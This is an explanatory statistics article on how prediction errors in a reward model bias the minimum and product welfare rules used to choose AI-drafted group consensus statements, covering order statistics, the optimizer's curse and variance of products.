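# Statistical bias when a group statement is chosen by the minimum or product of noisy predicted approvals

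## Choosing a group statement from predicted approvals

Some AI systems write a short statement on behalf of a group, on a question such as whether to lower speed limits, that every member should be able to accept. A language model can draft more statements in seconds than the members would want to read, so the system predicts how much each member would approve of each draft, combines these predictions into one score per draft, and presents the draft with the best score. The score can be the average of the predicted approvals, the lowest of them, or their product. The minimum and the product give more weight than the average does to a member who dislikes the statement. But the predictions contain errors, which affect a minimum or a product differently from an average. As a result, the winning statement's score can be systematically too high or too low, which statisticians call bias, and the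 errors can make the system more likely to choose certain kinds of statement.

### The original procedure

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, published the method in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). They recruited people in the United Kingdom and sorted them into groups of four or five. Each group received a political question, such as whether to re-nationalise the railways, and each member had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. A language model with 70 billion parameters then drafted 16 candidate statements from the question and all the opinions. The software shuffled the order of the opinions before each draft to make the candidates more varied.

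A second model, the reward model, predicted how strongly each member would agree with each candidate. It based each prediction, a single number, on only the question, the candidate and that member's opinion. For a group of five, it produced 80 predictions, five for each of the 16 candidates. A welfare function, a formula for turning several people's approvals into one score, then combined the five predictions for each candidate. The members rated the highest-scoring candidate on a seven-point scale.

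The members aren't asked about all 16 candidates, so the choice depends on the reward model's predictions. Bakker and colleagues trained this model on ratings from earlier participants. They paired the statements each participant had rated, dropped pairs whose ratings were within one point of each other, and trained the model to predict which statement in each remaining pair the participant had rated higher. They used 10,434 pairs to train the final version.

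The Habermas Machine, a successor from 2024, turns each member's predicted scores into a ranking and picks the winner by the Schulze method, a ranked-voting rule (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, 2026). *Habermolt* (2026) applies the same rule to statements that AI agents write and rank for the people they represent. Blair and Larson's system, described in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), keeps numerical scores instead. It builds a statement one word or word-piece at a time and searches for the text whose lowest score from any member is highest.

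### One formula, three rules

Bakker and colleagues took their welfare function from welfare economics. For n people with approvals u₁, …, uₙ it is

W = ( (u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n )^(1/(1−α))

where α, which is zero or more, sets the aversion to inequality. The higher α is, the more the least satisfied people count.

At α = 0 both exponents equal 1, and W is the ordinary mean. This is the utilitarian rule.

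At α = 1 the outer exponent, 1/(1 − α), is undefined, so W is defined separately as the n-th root of the product u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, which economists call Nash welfare. W approaches this value as α approaches 1. With ε = 1 − α, u^ε is close to 1 + ε ln u when ε is small, so the average inside the brackets is close to 1 + ε times the average of ln u. Raising this to the power 1/ε gives, as ε approaches 0, e to the power of the average logarithm, which equals the n-th root of the product.

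As α grows without limit, W approaches m, the lowest approval in the group. Factoring m out of the brackets leaves the ratios u/m. Each ratio is at least 1, so raising it to a negative exponent gives a value between 0 and 1. The least satisfied person contributes exactly 1, so the average inside the brackets lies between 1/n and 1, and W lies between m and m × n^(1/(α−1)). For five people, W exceeds m by at most 20 percent when α = 10 and by less than 2 percent when α = 100. The limit is the egalitarian rule, which many authors call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls.

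*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) derives this family of formulas, written as "power means" with p = 1 − α, from a few conditions. The score must rise when anyone's approval rises, must not depend on which person gave which approval, and must change continuously. People who are indifferent between two options must not affect the comparison, and multiplying all approvals by a common factor must not reverse it. With two conventions about units (doubling every approval doubles the score, and a group in which everyone's approval is 1 scores 1), only the power means satisfy these conditions. A further condition, that spreading the same average more evenly never lowers the score, rules out negative values of α. Cousins also notes that a power mean rises with p unless all approvals are equal, so for any one statement the minimum is never above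 the n-th root of the product, which is never above the mean.

The rules can disagree about which statement is best. Take three people and two statements:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.324 | 0.4 |
| Statement B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.216 | 0.6 |

Two people strongly approve of Statement A, but Person 3 clearly dissents. All three moderately approve of Statement B to the same degree. A wins on the mean and the product, while B wins on the minimum. In the formula, the winner changes at α ≈ 2.7. The product is more sensitive than the mean to Person 3's approval, although both choose A in this table. If Person 3's approval of A fell below about 0.27, B would also win on the product, while A would keep its lead on the mean all the way down to zero.

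Bakker and colleagues used the mean for their main results and found no reliable difference in members' ratings when they used the product or the minimum instead.

### What the scores have to mean

All three rules assume that a predicted approval of 0.6 means the same for one person as for another. Bakker and colleagues make this assumption "for simplicity". Tessler and colleagues call it questionable and add that it may reward participants who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option.

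The assumption matters more for the minimum and the product than for the mean. A reward model trained on pairs of statements rated by the same person learns how much better one statement is than the other for that person, but the pairs don't determine the overall level of that person's scores. Suppose the model's scores for Person 3 were all 0.3 higher, at 0.7 for A and 0.9 for B. Both means would rise by 0.1, so the gap between them would stay the same. But the lowest score of A would now be 0.7 and that of B still 0.6, so the minimum rule would switch from B to A although nobody's preferences had changed.

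Rankings remove this dependence on levels, but Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the Schulze method will override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. The minimum and the product are supposed to prevent that outcome. They also point out that in the Habermas Machine, the actual members make the final choice by ranking four statements, each selected by a simulated vote over 16 drafts.

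A product also needs inputs that are never negative, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive one. Bakker and colleagues' reward model can output negative scores. Blair and Larson avoid the problem by using two scales. They use log probabilities, which are never positive, to find the highest minimum, and plain probabilities to maximise a product, which they do for lotteries over statements, not for a single text. From here on, we assume that true approvals run from 0 to 1 and that a given value means the same for everyone. This assumption favours the minimum and product rules, and it isolates the effect of prediction error.

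### Notation

- n is the number of people in the group and K the number of candidate statements. Bakker and colleagues had n = 4 or 5 and K = 16.
- uᵢⱼ is the true approval of person i for statement j.
- ûᵢⱼ = uᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ is the predicted approval, and eᵢⱼ is the prediction error. The standard deviation of the error, roughly its typical size, is σ.
- Wⱼ is the true score of statement j, computed from the true approvals under whichever rule is in use.
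- Ŵⱼ is the plug-in score, which comes from putting the predictions into the same rule as if they were the true approvals.

In the simplest case the errors average zero and are independent across people and statements. Real errors need not be either.

### Bias, variance and order statistics

A dice example illustrates the statistical terms. A fair die averages 3.5, but someone who does not know this could estimate the average from a few throws.

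Suppose we estimate the average value of a fair six-sided die, 3.5, from one or two throws. Bias is the average estimate minus the true value, and variance is the average squared distance of the estimate from its own average. A single throw has zero bias and a variance of 2.92. The mean of two throws also has zero bias, and half the variance, 1.46. The lower of two throws averages 2.53, so its bias is −0.97, although its variance, 1.97, is smaller than that of a single throw.

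The lower of two throws is an example of an order statistic. When five dice are thrown, their values sorted from lowest to highest are the five order statistics. The lowest averages 1.57, the middle one 3.5 and the highest 5.43. Every die is fair, so these averages differ only because the values are sorted. The minimum rule takes the lowest order statistic of n predicted approvals.

Even if the predictions are right on average for each person, the group's score can be wrong on average, because the predictions are noisy. Cousins states this in general for welfare functions. He also proves that if the estimates of individual approvals converge on the true values as data accumulate, the score computed from them converges on the true score.

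### Score bias and choice loss

A choice among K statements depends only on how their scores rank. Taking the n-th root of the product preserves this ranking if the approvals are not negative and n is fixed, so the product and its root always choose the same statement. In the table above, A beats B by 0.324 to 0.216 on the product and by 0.687 to 0.600 on the cube root. The bias of the score does depend on which version the system reports, so a claim about how biased "Nash welfare" is remains ambiguous unless it specifies the product or the root.

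Errors can harm a group in two ways. *Score bias* is the average of Ŵⱼ − Wⱼ, a statement's plug-in score minus its true score. *Choice loss* is the true score that the group gives up when errors lead it to choose the wrong statement. It equals the highest true score among the K candidates minus the true score of the candidate with the highest plug-in score, so it is never negative, and it is zero when the best statement wins.

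Bias in the scores and choice loss can each occur without the other. If every plug-in score is exactly 0.1 too low, the ranking doesn't change and the choice loss is zero. The bias still matters to anyone who uses the scores themselves. An organiser who publishes a statement only if its lowest predicted approval exceeds 0.5 would reject one whose true minimum is 0.55, because its score would be 0.45.

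For the opposite case, take the mean rule and two statements with true scores of 0.70 and 0.60. Let each plug-in score be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, with equal chances and independently. Neither score has any bias. But one time in four the better statement comes out at 0.50 and the worse at 0.80, and the worse one wins. The average choice loss is a quarter of 0.10, or 0.025. (The winner's reported score is also too high on average, an effect known as the optimizer's curse, even though neither statement's score is biased before the choice.)

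Score bias leads to choice loss when it differs between statements by enough to reverse their order. Subtracting the same amount from every score corrects the reported score but does not change a wrong choice.

### Two different minimums

Maximising the lowest approval in a group is an egalitarian rule that is easy to confuse with a rule for acting under uncertainty, also called maximin. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, describes the rule for uncertainty as choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The egalitarian rule instead takes the minimum over people, and it expresses a view about fairness. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called the two rules "two very different things" and set out to defend the criterion of fairness without relying on the rule for uncertainty.

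Choosing from predicted approvals can involve both concern for the least satisfied person and caution about prediction errors, but the first does not imply the second. Suppose the entries in the table are predictions, accurate to within 0.05 for statement A but only to within 0.3 for statement B. The minimum rule as Bakker and colleagues defined it uses the predictions without adjusting for error, so B wins by 0.6 to 0.4. A cautious egalitarian would first lower every approval to its worst plausible value. The lowest approval is then 0.35 for A and 0.30 for B, so A wins. A cautious utilitarian, who averages the lowered approvals, also chooses A, by 0.68 to 0.30.

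## What noise does to the minimum

Suppose two people each have a true approval of 0.6 for a statement. The reward model predicts 0.5 for one and 0.7 for the other, and each person is equally likely to get the lower number. Each person's prediction is right on average. But the lower prediction is always 0.5, so the plug-in minimum is 0.1 too low.

Taking the lowest prediction for each statement as its score biases the scores downwards. Picking the statement with the highest score biases the winner's score upwards, because a statement is more likely to win when errors raise its score. The size of each bias depends on how the true approvals are spread within the group, so errors change which statement wins as well as its score.

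### One fixed statement

If every prediction for a statement is right on average, the plug-in minimum, which is the lowest of those predictions, averages at or below the true minimum, even before the statement is compared with others. The plug-in minimum can never exceed the prediction for the dissenter, the person with the lowest true approval. That prediction averages out at the dissenter's true approval, which is the true minimum. The errors don't need to be normal, independent or equal in size.

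A function is concave if its value at the average of two inputs is never below the average of its values at those inputs. Jensen's inequality generalizes the result above by showing that adding noise that averages zero to the inputs of any concave function can lower its expected value but never raise it. Cousins proves that the minimum is concave. In the example above, the two possible pairs of predictions average to (0.6, 0.6), which has a minimum of 0.6, while each pair has a minimum of 0.5.

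Suppose all n people have the same true approval and the errors are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. If Φ(c) is the probability that an error falls below cσ, then the lowest of n errors exceeds cσ with probability (1 − Φ(c))ⁿ, because all n errors must exceed it. Averaging over this distribution gives the size of the shortfall, shown in the second column of the table. The last column gives the result of the same calculation for a group in which one person's true approval is 3σ below everyone else's.

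| n | Shortfall, equal approvals | σ√(2 ln n) | Shortfall, one dissenter 3σ below the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.18σ | 0.01σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 1.79σ | 0.03σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ | 0.06σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 2.80σ | 0.16σ |

If five people each approve of a statement at 0.60 and σ = 0.1, the expected plug-in minimum is 0.48. An organiser with a threshold of 0.5 would reject the statement more often than not.

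The third column is an upper limit that the shortfall approaches slowly. It comes from a standard argument about the highest of n errors, which for normal errors is the mirror image of the lowest. For any positive λ, e raised to λ times the highest error is at most the sum of the same expression over all n errors, and each term in that sum averages e^(λ²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality again, the expected highest error is then at most (ln n)/λ + λσ²/2. This limit is smallest when λ = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n). It is about twice the true shortfall for two people and still a quarter too high for fifty.

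As the group grows, the plug-in minimum varies less from one set of predictions to the next, but its average moves further from the truth. Its standard deviation is 0.67σ for five people with equal approvals and 0.59σ for ten, compared with σ for a single prediction. If a developer reran the reward model with fresh errors and the lowest score barely moved, that would not be evidence that the score was accurate.

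### Why the spread of approvals matters

The shortfall nearly vanishes when there is a clear dissenter. Prediction errors are then rarely large enough to put anyone else below the dissenter, so the minimum is almost always the dissenter's predicted approval, which is right on average.

The lowest prediction is always at least the lowest true approval plus the lowest error, so the expected shortfall is at most the expected size of the lowest error. It reaches that limit when all true approvals are equal. If no error is ever larger than some bound b and the dissenter's true approval is more than 2b below the next lowest, the errors can't change who comes lowest, and the expected shortfall is zero. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves the corresponding results for the highest of several noisy scores, and changing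 the signs gives the results for the lowest.

Between these extremes, the shortfall depends mainly on how many people have approvals close to the lowest. If two people tie for the lowest approval and the rest are far above them, the shortfall is 0.56σ, the same as for a group of two. If three tie, it is 0.85σ.

### Why no correction works for every statement

Adding the same correction to every plug-in minimum would not remove the bias, because the shortfall depends on how many people are tied near the bottom. In a group of five, adding 1.16σ would be right for a statement that all five approve of equally. But a statement with a clear dissenter has almost no shortfall, so its corrected score would be more than one standard deviation too high. To apply the right correction, the system would have to know how many people are tied near the bottom, and it can only estimate this from the noisy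 predictions.

A better formula can't remove the bias altogether, because the minimum does not change smoothly with the true approvals. Suppose two people are tied for the lowest approval. Raising one person's approval slightly leaves the minimum where it was, while lowering it by the same amount lowers the minimum by that amount, so a graph of the minimum has a corner at the tie. *Impossibility Results for Nondifferentiable Functionals* (Hirano and Porter, 2012) proves that, for quantities with such corners, every estimator is biased for at least some true values near the corner, even in the limit of large samples, when bias is measured relative to the remaining noise. Nor can any estimator be exactly as likely to come out too high as too low for all those values.

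When prediction errors are normal, no formula for estimating the true minimum from the predictions is right on average for all possible true approvals. The expected value of any such formula is an average over bell curves centred on the true approvals, so it changes smoothly as those approvals shift. The true minimum has a corner wherever the two lowest approvals are equal, so a smooth function can't match it everywhere.

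The theorem still allows an estimator with a small bias, or one that is right on average over some stated distribution of true approvals. It matters only when the lowest approvals are nearly tied. But the statements a consensus system is meant to find do have such near-ties, because everyone accepts them to about the same degree.

### The optimizer's curse

The upward bias comes from choosing the best of several noisy scores. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which studies decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They assumed that each option's estimate is right on average. Even so, a decision maker who always follows the recommendation gets less, on average, than the recommended option's estimated value.

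The proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) needs two comparisons. Here "the winner" is the option with the highest estimate, and "the best" is the option with the highest true value.

1. The true value of the winner is no higher than the true value of the best. So the winner's estimate minus its own true value is at least the winner's estimate minus the best option's true value.
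2. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate. So this second difference is at least the best option's estimate minus the best option's true value.

The last quantity is the error on one fixed option, and it averages zero. The winner's error is never smaller than that option's error, so its average is zero or more.

If all the options have the same true value and the errors are independent and normal, the winner's error is the highest of K errors. Smith and Winkler found that it averages 0.85σ for three options. The average rises to 1.16σ for five options and 1.54σ for ten. These last two figures match the shortfalls for groups of five and ten above, because the highest of several normal errors is on average as far above zero as the lowest is below it. For 16 options, the number of drafts that Bakker and colleagues compared, the average is 1.77σ.

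True differences between the options reduce the overestimate, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported in 2006. They simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, where Δ is measured in standard deviations of the error (σ). Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the results after a consultant pointed out an error in the simulation. In the corrected results, the average overestimate at Δ = 1 is 0.54σ, up from 0.22σ in the original paper, and the best option is chosen 73 percent of the time. At Δ = 2, the best option is chosen 92 percent of the time, and the average overestimate is still 0.21σ.

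When all three options are equally good, the overestimate is largest but the choice loss is zero. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, makes the general point that an optimizer's decisions need not be bad, even though the naive estimate of how well they will turn out is too optimistic.

People who publish such estimates rarely correct for this optimism. Bastani et al. (2026), in *False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, surveyed recent papers in *Management Science* and found 55 that reported an improvement from data-driven decisions. All but two used a model's own estimates to evaluate the decisions, which leaves the optimism in place. A consensus system has the same bias if it reports the winning statement's predicted minimum as the group's level of agreement.

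Smith and Winkler's own remedy is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards a prior average, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier.

### The two biases combined

The optimizer's curse assumes scores that are right on average, and plug-in minima are not. The two comparisons in the proof still hold for any scores, so the winner's score minus its true value is, on average, at least as high as the same difference for the truly best statement. Under the minimum rule, the best statement's difference is zero or negative on average, and no lower than −1.16σ with five people. The winner's plug-in minimum also cannot exceed the prediction for that statement's own dissenter, so its error is at most the error on that prediction. That error is at most the highest of K such errors, one per statement, which averages 1.77σ for 16 statements. With five people and 16 statements, the average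 error of the winning score is therefore between −1.16σ and +1.77σ, depending on the true approvals.

Suppose first that every person approves of every statement equally. All n errors on a statement exceed cσ with probability (1 − Φ(c))ⁿ, so the errors of all K plug-in minima are below cσ with probability (1 − (1 − Φ(c))ⁿ)^K. Setting this probability to one half and solving for c gives the median error of the winning score, cσ.

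| n | Median error of the winning minimum, K = 16 | K at which the median error is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.39σ | 5 |
| 4 | +0.12σ | 11 |
| 5 | −0.08σ | 22 |
| 10 | −0.61σ | 710 |

In a group of three, choosing the best of 16 statements raises the winner's score more than taking the minimum of noisy predictions lowers it, so the score is usually too high. In a group of ten, the minimum has the larger effect and the score is usually too low. For n people, the median error is zero when the number of statements, K, is about 0.69 × 2ⁿ. This is because a statement's plug-in minimum is above the truth only if all n errors are positive, which happens for one statement in 2ⁿ on average. With that value of K, there is a one-half chance that at least one statement has all positive errors. For 20 people, K would have to be about 727,000.

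Bakker and colleagues used groups of four or five and 16 drafts. At those sizes, the downward bias from taking the minimum and the upward bias from picking the highest-scoring draft roughly cancel. If their participants had approved of all the drafts equally and the errors had been independent, the winning draft's predicted minimum would typically have been nearly right. That accuracy would have been a coincidence of group size and number of drafts, and it would have disappeared once the approvals were unequal.

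The same reversal appears in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) presents an algorithm that keeps N separate estimates of each action's value, takes the lowest estimate for each action, and then takes the highest of those. With N = 1 the result is likely to be an overestimate. As N grows the overestimate shrinks, and beyond some N it becomes an underestimate. Because the N estimates for an action all describe the same quantity, a designer can choose N so that the biases roughly cancel. In a group, n is the number of people, each with their own approval, so it can't be chosen this way. The number of drafts can be adjusted, but the right number depends on how the true approvals are spread.

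Consider a group in which one member dislikes every draft. Let this person's true approval be 0.2 for all 16 statements and everyone else's 0.8, with σ = 0.1. The lowest prediction for each statement is almost always the dissenter's, so there is no shortfall to offset the curse. The system picks the statement with the highest of 16 noisy predictions for one person, and the full inflation of 1.77σ returns. On average the winning statement reports a minimum of 0.38 when the truth is 0.2. Its choice loss is zero, because all 16 statements have the same true minimum, but anyone who reads the score would think the dissenter nearly twice as content as they are. This is the most troubling case for a rule meant to protect the least satisfied person: the score is most inflated where one person is clearly worse off than the rest whatever the group publishes. (If the gap between the dissenter and the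 others is only 3σ, the inflation is slightly smaller, because one of the others sometimes has the lowest prediction.)

### The tilt against evenly approved statements

So far the candidate statements have all had the same pattern of approval. When the patterns differ, the shortfalls differ too, and the errors can reverse the ranking. Suppose there are five people and two statements, with σ = 0.1.

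| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| True approvals | 0.64 from all five | 0.60 from one, 0.90 from four |
| True minimum | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Expected plug-in minimum | 0.524 | 0.597 |
| Score bias | −0.116 | −0.003 |

A has the better true minimum, so the minimum rule should choose it. But the minimum of its predicted approvals is, on average, 0.07 below B's. When the rule chooses between the two, it picks B 73 percent of the time, and the average choice loss is 0.03 out of a possible 0.04.

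B usually wins because A has more predictions that could be the lowest. Suppose A had no lead and all five people approved of it at 0.60, the same as B's dissenter. The lowest prediction would then be one of six, five for A and one for B, since the other four predictions for B are too high to matter. Each of the six is equally likely to be the lowest, and A loses whenever the lowest is one of its own. B would therefore win about five times in six, although the two statements have the same true minimum. A's actual lead of 0.04 reduces this only to 73 percent. Even with that lead, at least one of A's five predictions falls below 0.60 in 88 percent of cases, and one is enough to pull down its score. B's score depends almost entirely on the prediction for its dissenter, which falls below 0.60 half the time.

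If everyone in this example approved of A at 0.70, one standard deviation above the approval of B's dissenter, B would still win 55 percent of the time, and the average choice loss would rise to 0.055.

A and B have equal expected scores when A's true lead equals the difference between the two shortfalls. The next table gives this lead for different group sizes, with one dissenter at 0.60 and everyone else at 0.90 for statement B.

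| n | True lead A needs | True approval A needs from everyone | How often B wins if A leads by only 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 84% |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 95% |

These leads give A only a roughly even chance of winning, and it would need larger ones to win reliably. The figures are proportional to σ, so halving the prediction error would halve every entry in the second column. They also assume independent errors. An error that raised or lowered everyone's prediction for a statement together would not produce the same shortfall.

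Comparing more drafts (a larger K) raises the winner's reported score and, in this example, makes the choice less egalitarian. Suppose the system compares 16 statements for the group of five, eight like A and eight like B. A high plug-in minimum requires five favourable errors on an A-type statement but only one on a B-type statement, so the B-type statements gain far more from the extra drafts. An A-type statement wins only about 3 percent of the time. In the other 97 percent of cases, the dissenter's true approval of the winning statement is 0.60. The winner's reported minimum is typically about 0.73, well above the true minimum of every candidate.

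The tilt also occurs when the competing statement's approval is uneven. A statement with two dissenters at 0.60 and three supporters at 0.90 has the same true minimum as B, so a strict egalitarian would be indifferent between them. Yet B wins about two times in three, because two of the three people at 0.60 are dissenters from the other statement, and the lowest prediction is equally likely to fall on any of the three. In each of these comparisons, the errors favour the statement with a single dissenter. A lone dissenter is the kind a group is most likely to overlook, which the minimum rule is meant to prevent. B also has a higher average approval than the evenly approved statement, 0.84 against 0.64, so in that comparison prediction errors push the minimum rule towards the statement that the mean rule would choose.

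### Statements that differ in noise

Prediction errors may also be larger for some statements than for others, for instance when a draft raises a point that none of the members' opinions mentioned. When the score is right on average, choosing the highest favours the noisier options. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects came from one distribution with a standard deviation of 100 lives. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for 15 "grounded" charities and 200 lives for 15 "speculative" ones. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93 percent of the time, and this was usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored the speculative charities and took the top grounded one saved nearly twice as many lives on average.

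Under the minimum rule, noise can raise or lower a statement's chance of winning. If all n people's true approval of a statement is u, the chance that its plug-in minimum exceeds u + c is (1 − Φ(c/σ))ⁿ. This chance rises with σ when c is positive and falls when c is negative. So more noise helps a draft when the score needed to win is above its true approval, and hurts it when that score is below. With 16 evenly approved drafts of equal merit, the score needed to win is usually above the true approval for a group of three and below it for a group of ten. A draft with a clear dissenter behaves more like one of titotal's charities, because its score is close to a single unbiased prediction. More noise leaves its average score almost unchanged but makes a very high score more likely.

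## What noise does to the product

Suppose again that two people each have a true approval of 0.6 for a statement. This time the reward model predicts either 0.5 or 0.7 for each person, independently and with equal probability. The product of the two predictions is then equally likely to be 0.25, 0.35, 0.35 or 0.49. These values average 0.36, which is the true product. The minimum of the two predictions averages 0.55, which is 0.05 below the true minimum.

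For any fixed statement, the product is right on average if each prediction is right on average and the errors are independent. Multiplying out (u₁ + e₁)(u₂ + e₂) gives u₁u₂ plus three terms that each contain an error and average zero. The same holds for any number of people. The score bias is therefore zero both for a statement with a clear dissenter and for an evenly approved one, whereas under the minimum rule the bias differs between them. But even when the product is right on average, it can still be far from the true value most of the time.

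### How far the product strays

Let c be a person's relative error, which is σ divided by that person's true approval. With σ = 0.1 and a true approval of 0.5, c is 0.2. The average of a squared prediction is u² + σ², or u²(1 + c²). For independent errors, the average of the squared product is the product of these averages. Subtracting the square of the true product, and then dividing by it, gives the relative variance:

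(1 + c₁²)(1 + c₂²) … (1 + cₙ²) − 1

Goodman (1961), in *A Note on the Exact Variance of Products*, gives this formula for any number of independent factors, extending his earlier work on two. He says it first appeared in a 1952 paper by Shellard. The square root of the formula is the relative standard deviation, the typical size of the error as a share of the true product.

A common shortcut for the variance of the product keeps only the sum of the c² terms. *Note on the moments of random variables product* (Kornacki, 2017) shows that this always understates the variance, because the dropped terms are all positive. With three factors and c = 0.23, the shortcut captures 95 percent of the variance. At c = 0.2, it captures 92 percent for five people, 67 percent for twenty and 33 percent for fifty.

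The second column of the next table gives exact values for c = 0.2. The other columns are approximate and assume normal errors and equal approvals. The last two columns describe the winner among 16 statements of equal merit.

| n | Relative standard deviation | Median product ÷ true product | Winner's average product ÷ true product | Winner's geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 2.0 | 14% too high |
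| 20 | 1.09 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 6% too high |
| 50 | 2.47 | 0.35 | about 6 | 3% too high |

For a fixed statement and fifty people, half of all plug-in products are below 35 percent of the true product. A few very large overestimates raise the average to the true value, so the estimate is unbiased even though any single product is probably too low.

Goodman also shows how to estimate the variance from the data. Adapted to predictions with a known σ, the estimate is the product of all the û² minus the product of all the (û² − σ²). It is unbiased because û² − σ² has expected value u². If the predictions for five people are all 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the plug-in product is 0.031 and its estimated standard deviation is 0.013, or 43 percent of the score. A system could report this standard deviation next to the product with almost no extra computation.

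### Large inflation, same choice

In the fourth column of the table, the product rule seems to get much worse as groups grow. The winner's average product is twice its true value for five people and 3.7 times for twenty. This inflation is the optimizer's curse applied to a score with a very wide spread.

The last column scores the same winners by the geometric mean (the n-th root of the product), which ranks statements in the same order. As the group grows, the inflation falls from 14 percent to 6 percent on this scale, although it rises on the product scale. The inflation therefore cannot measure how well the system chooses. In this example the choice loss is zero for every group size, because all 16 statements are equally good.

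Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024) object to the raw product for a related reason in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*. In a group of n people, multiplying everyone's approval by a constant multiplies the geometric mean by that constant, but it multiplies the product by the constant raised to the power n. If all approvals rise by 10 percent, the product rises by 61 percent for five people and by 573 percent for twenty. Raw products from groups of different sizes are therefore not comparable, even if the predictions are exact.

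The inflation still matters to anyone who acts on the reported number. Suppose an organiser publishes a statement for five people only if its product exceeds 0.05, and each person's true approval of each of the 16 drafts is 0.5. The true product is 0.031, so no draft should pass. With σ = 0.1, the winning draft passes more than 80% of the time.

Reporting the geometric mean instead of the product reduces the typical error but brings back a small downward bias for a fixed statement, because the geometric mean is concave. In the example with predictions of 0.5 and 0.7, it averages 0.596 instead of 0.6. With c = 0.2 and equal approvals, the shortfall is about 2 percent for any group of five or more. For most groups, the geometric mean is a better number to publish than the product, which is unbiased but typically far off.

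### Errors on low approvals

A prediction error of a given size changes the product more when the true approval is low. When four people approve of a statement at 0.8 and a fifth at 0.2, a prediction that is 0.1 too low for the fifth person halves the product but lowers the mean only from 0.68 to 0.66. The same error for one of the other four lowers the product by an eighth.

The product is easier to analyse through its logarithm, which is the sum of the logarithms of the predicted approvals. If a prediction is the true approval u plus a small error e with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its logarithm is approximately ln u + e/u − e²/(2u²). The middle term averages zero, so the bias is about −σ²/(2u²). With σ = 0.1, the bias is −0.008 at an approval of 0.8 and −0.125 at 0.2. The typical error in the logarithm, σ/u, rises from 0.125 to 0.5. One person at 0.2 therefore adds as much variance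 to the logarithm of the product as sixteen people at 0.8.

Noise works against statements with a dissenter little, if at all, despite their larger negative bias. The statement above has the same true product, 0.082, as one that all five people approve of at 0.606. With independent normal errors, each wins about half the time when the two are compared. The dissenter's prediction is as likely to be too high as too low. The bias in the logarithm comes mainly from a few very low predictions, and a statement with such a prediction loses no matter how low the prediction is.

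With more drafts, noise favours the statement with the dissenter. The relative standard deviation of its product is 0.57, against 0.38 for the evenly approved statement, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to come from the noisier candidates. With eight drafts of each kind, the rule chooses one with a dissenter about two times in three. Since the true products are equal, this choice does not lower the true product. But if everyone's approval of the evenly approved drafts rises to 0.65, their true product is 42 percent higher than the others', and the rule still chooses a draft with a dissenter about three times in ten.

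The minimum rule also favoured statements with a lone dissenter, but that effect began with the score bias and appeared even with only two drafts. The product rule produces a similar but weaker effect, and only when there are many drafts.

### One prediction near zero

If anyone's approval is zero, the product is zero whatever the others think. This veto is partly intended when the rule is meant to protect dissenters. But a prediction that is near zero by mistake has much the same effect.

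The same problem arises in pattern recognition, where a system may multiply the probabilities that several classifiers assign to the same answer. *On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998) calls the product "a severe rule", because a single classifier can block an answer by giving it a probability close to zero. The paper compared several ways of combining classifiers, including in a test that verified people's identities from frontal face, profile and voice. The sum, which ranks options as the mean does, performed best, and the paper's sensitivity analysis attributes this to the sum's resilience to errors in the individual probabilities. This result applies only partly to consensus statements, because the classifiers were all estimating the same correct answer, so overruling an outlier was usually right, whereas a group member who disapproves is not making an error.

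Suppose that once in fifty predictions the reward model wrongly predicts an approval of 0.02 for someone whose true approval is 0.6. The product then falls to a thirtieth of its correct value, and the statement has almost no chance of winning. In a group of five, nearly one statement in ten would be falsely vetoed this way. The group loses little if the remaining drafts are about as good, but it loses more when one draft is clearly the best, because that draft is as likely to be vetoed by mistake as any other. Smoothing weakens the veto by keeping every estimate away from zero, and some systems that multiply approval across opinion groups use it.

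### Why Nash welfare can need large samples

Cousins gives an example of how hard the geometric mean is to estimate near zero. Everyone in one group has a utility of 1. In a second group, each observation is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the average utility is p. The Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the two groups' averages, √(1 × p) = √p.

When p is estimated from m observations, all of them are zero with probability (1 − p)^m. With p = 0.05 and m = 20, this happens 36 percent of the time. The estimated welfare is then zero, while the true value is 0.22. Averaged over all possible samples, the estimate is 0.17. The estimate of the raw product, which here equals p, is unbiased, and an all-zero sample makes it only 0.05 too low.

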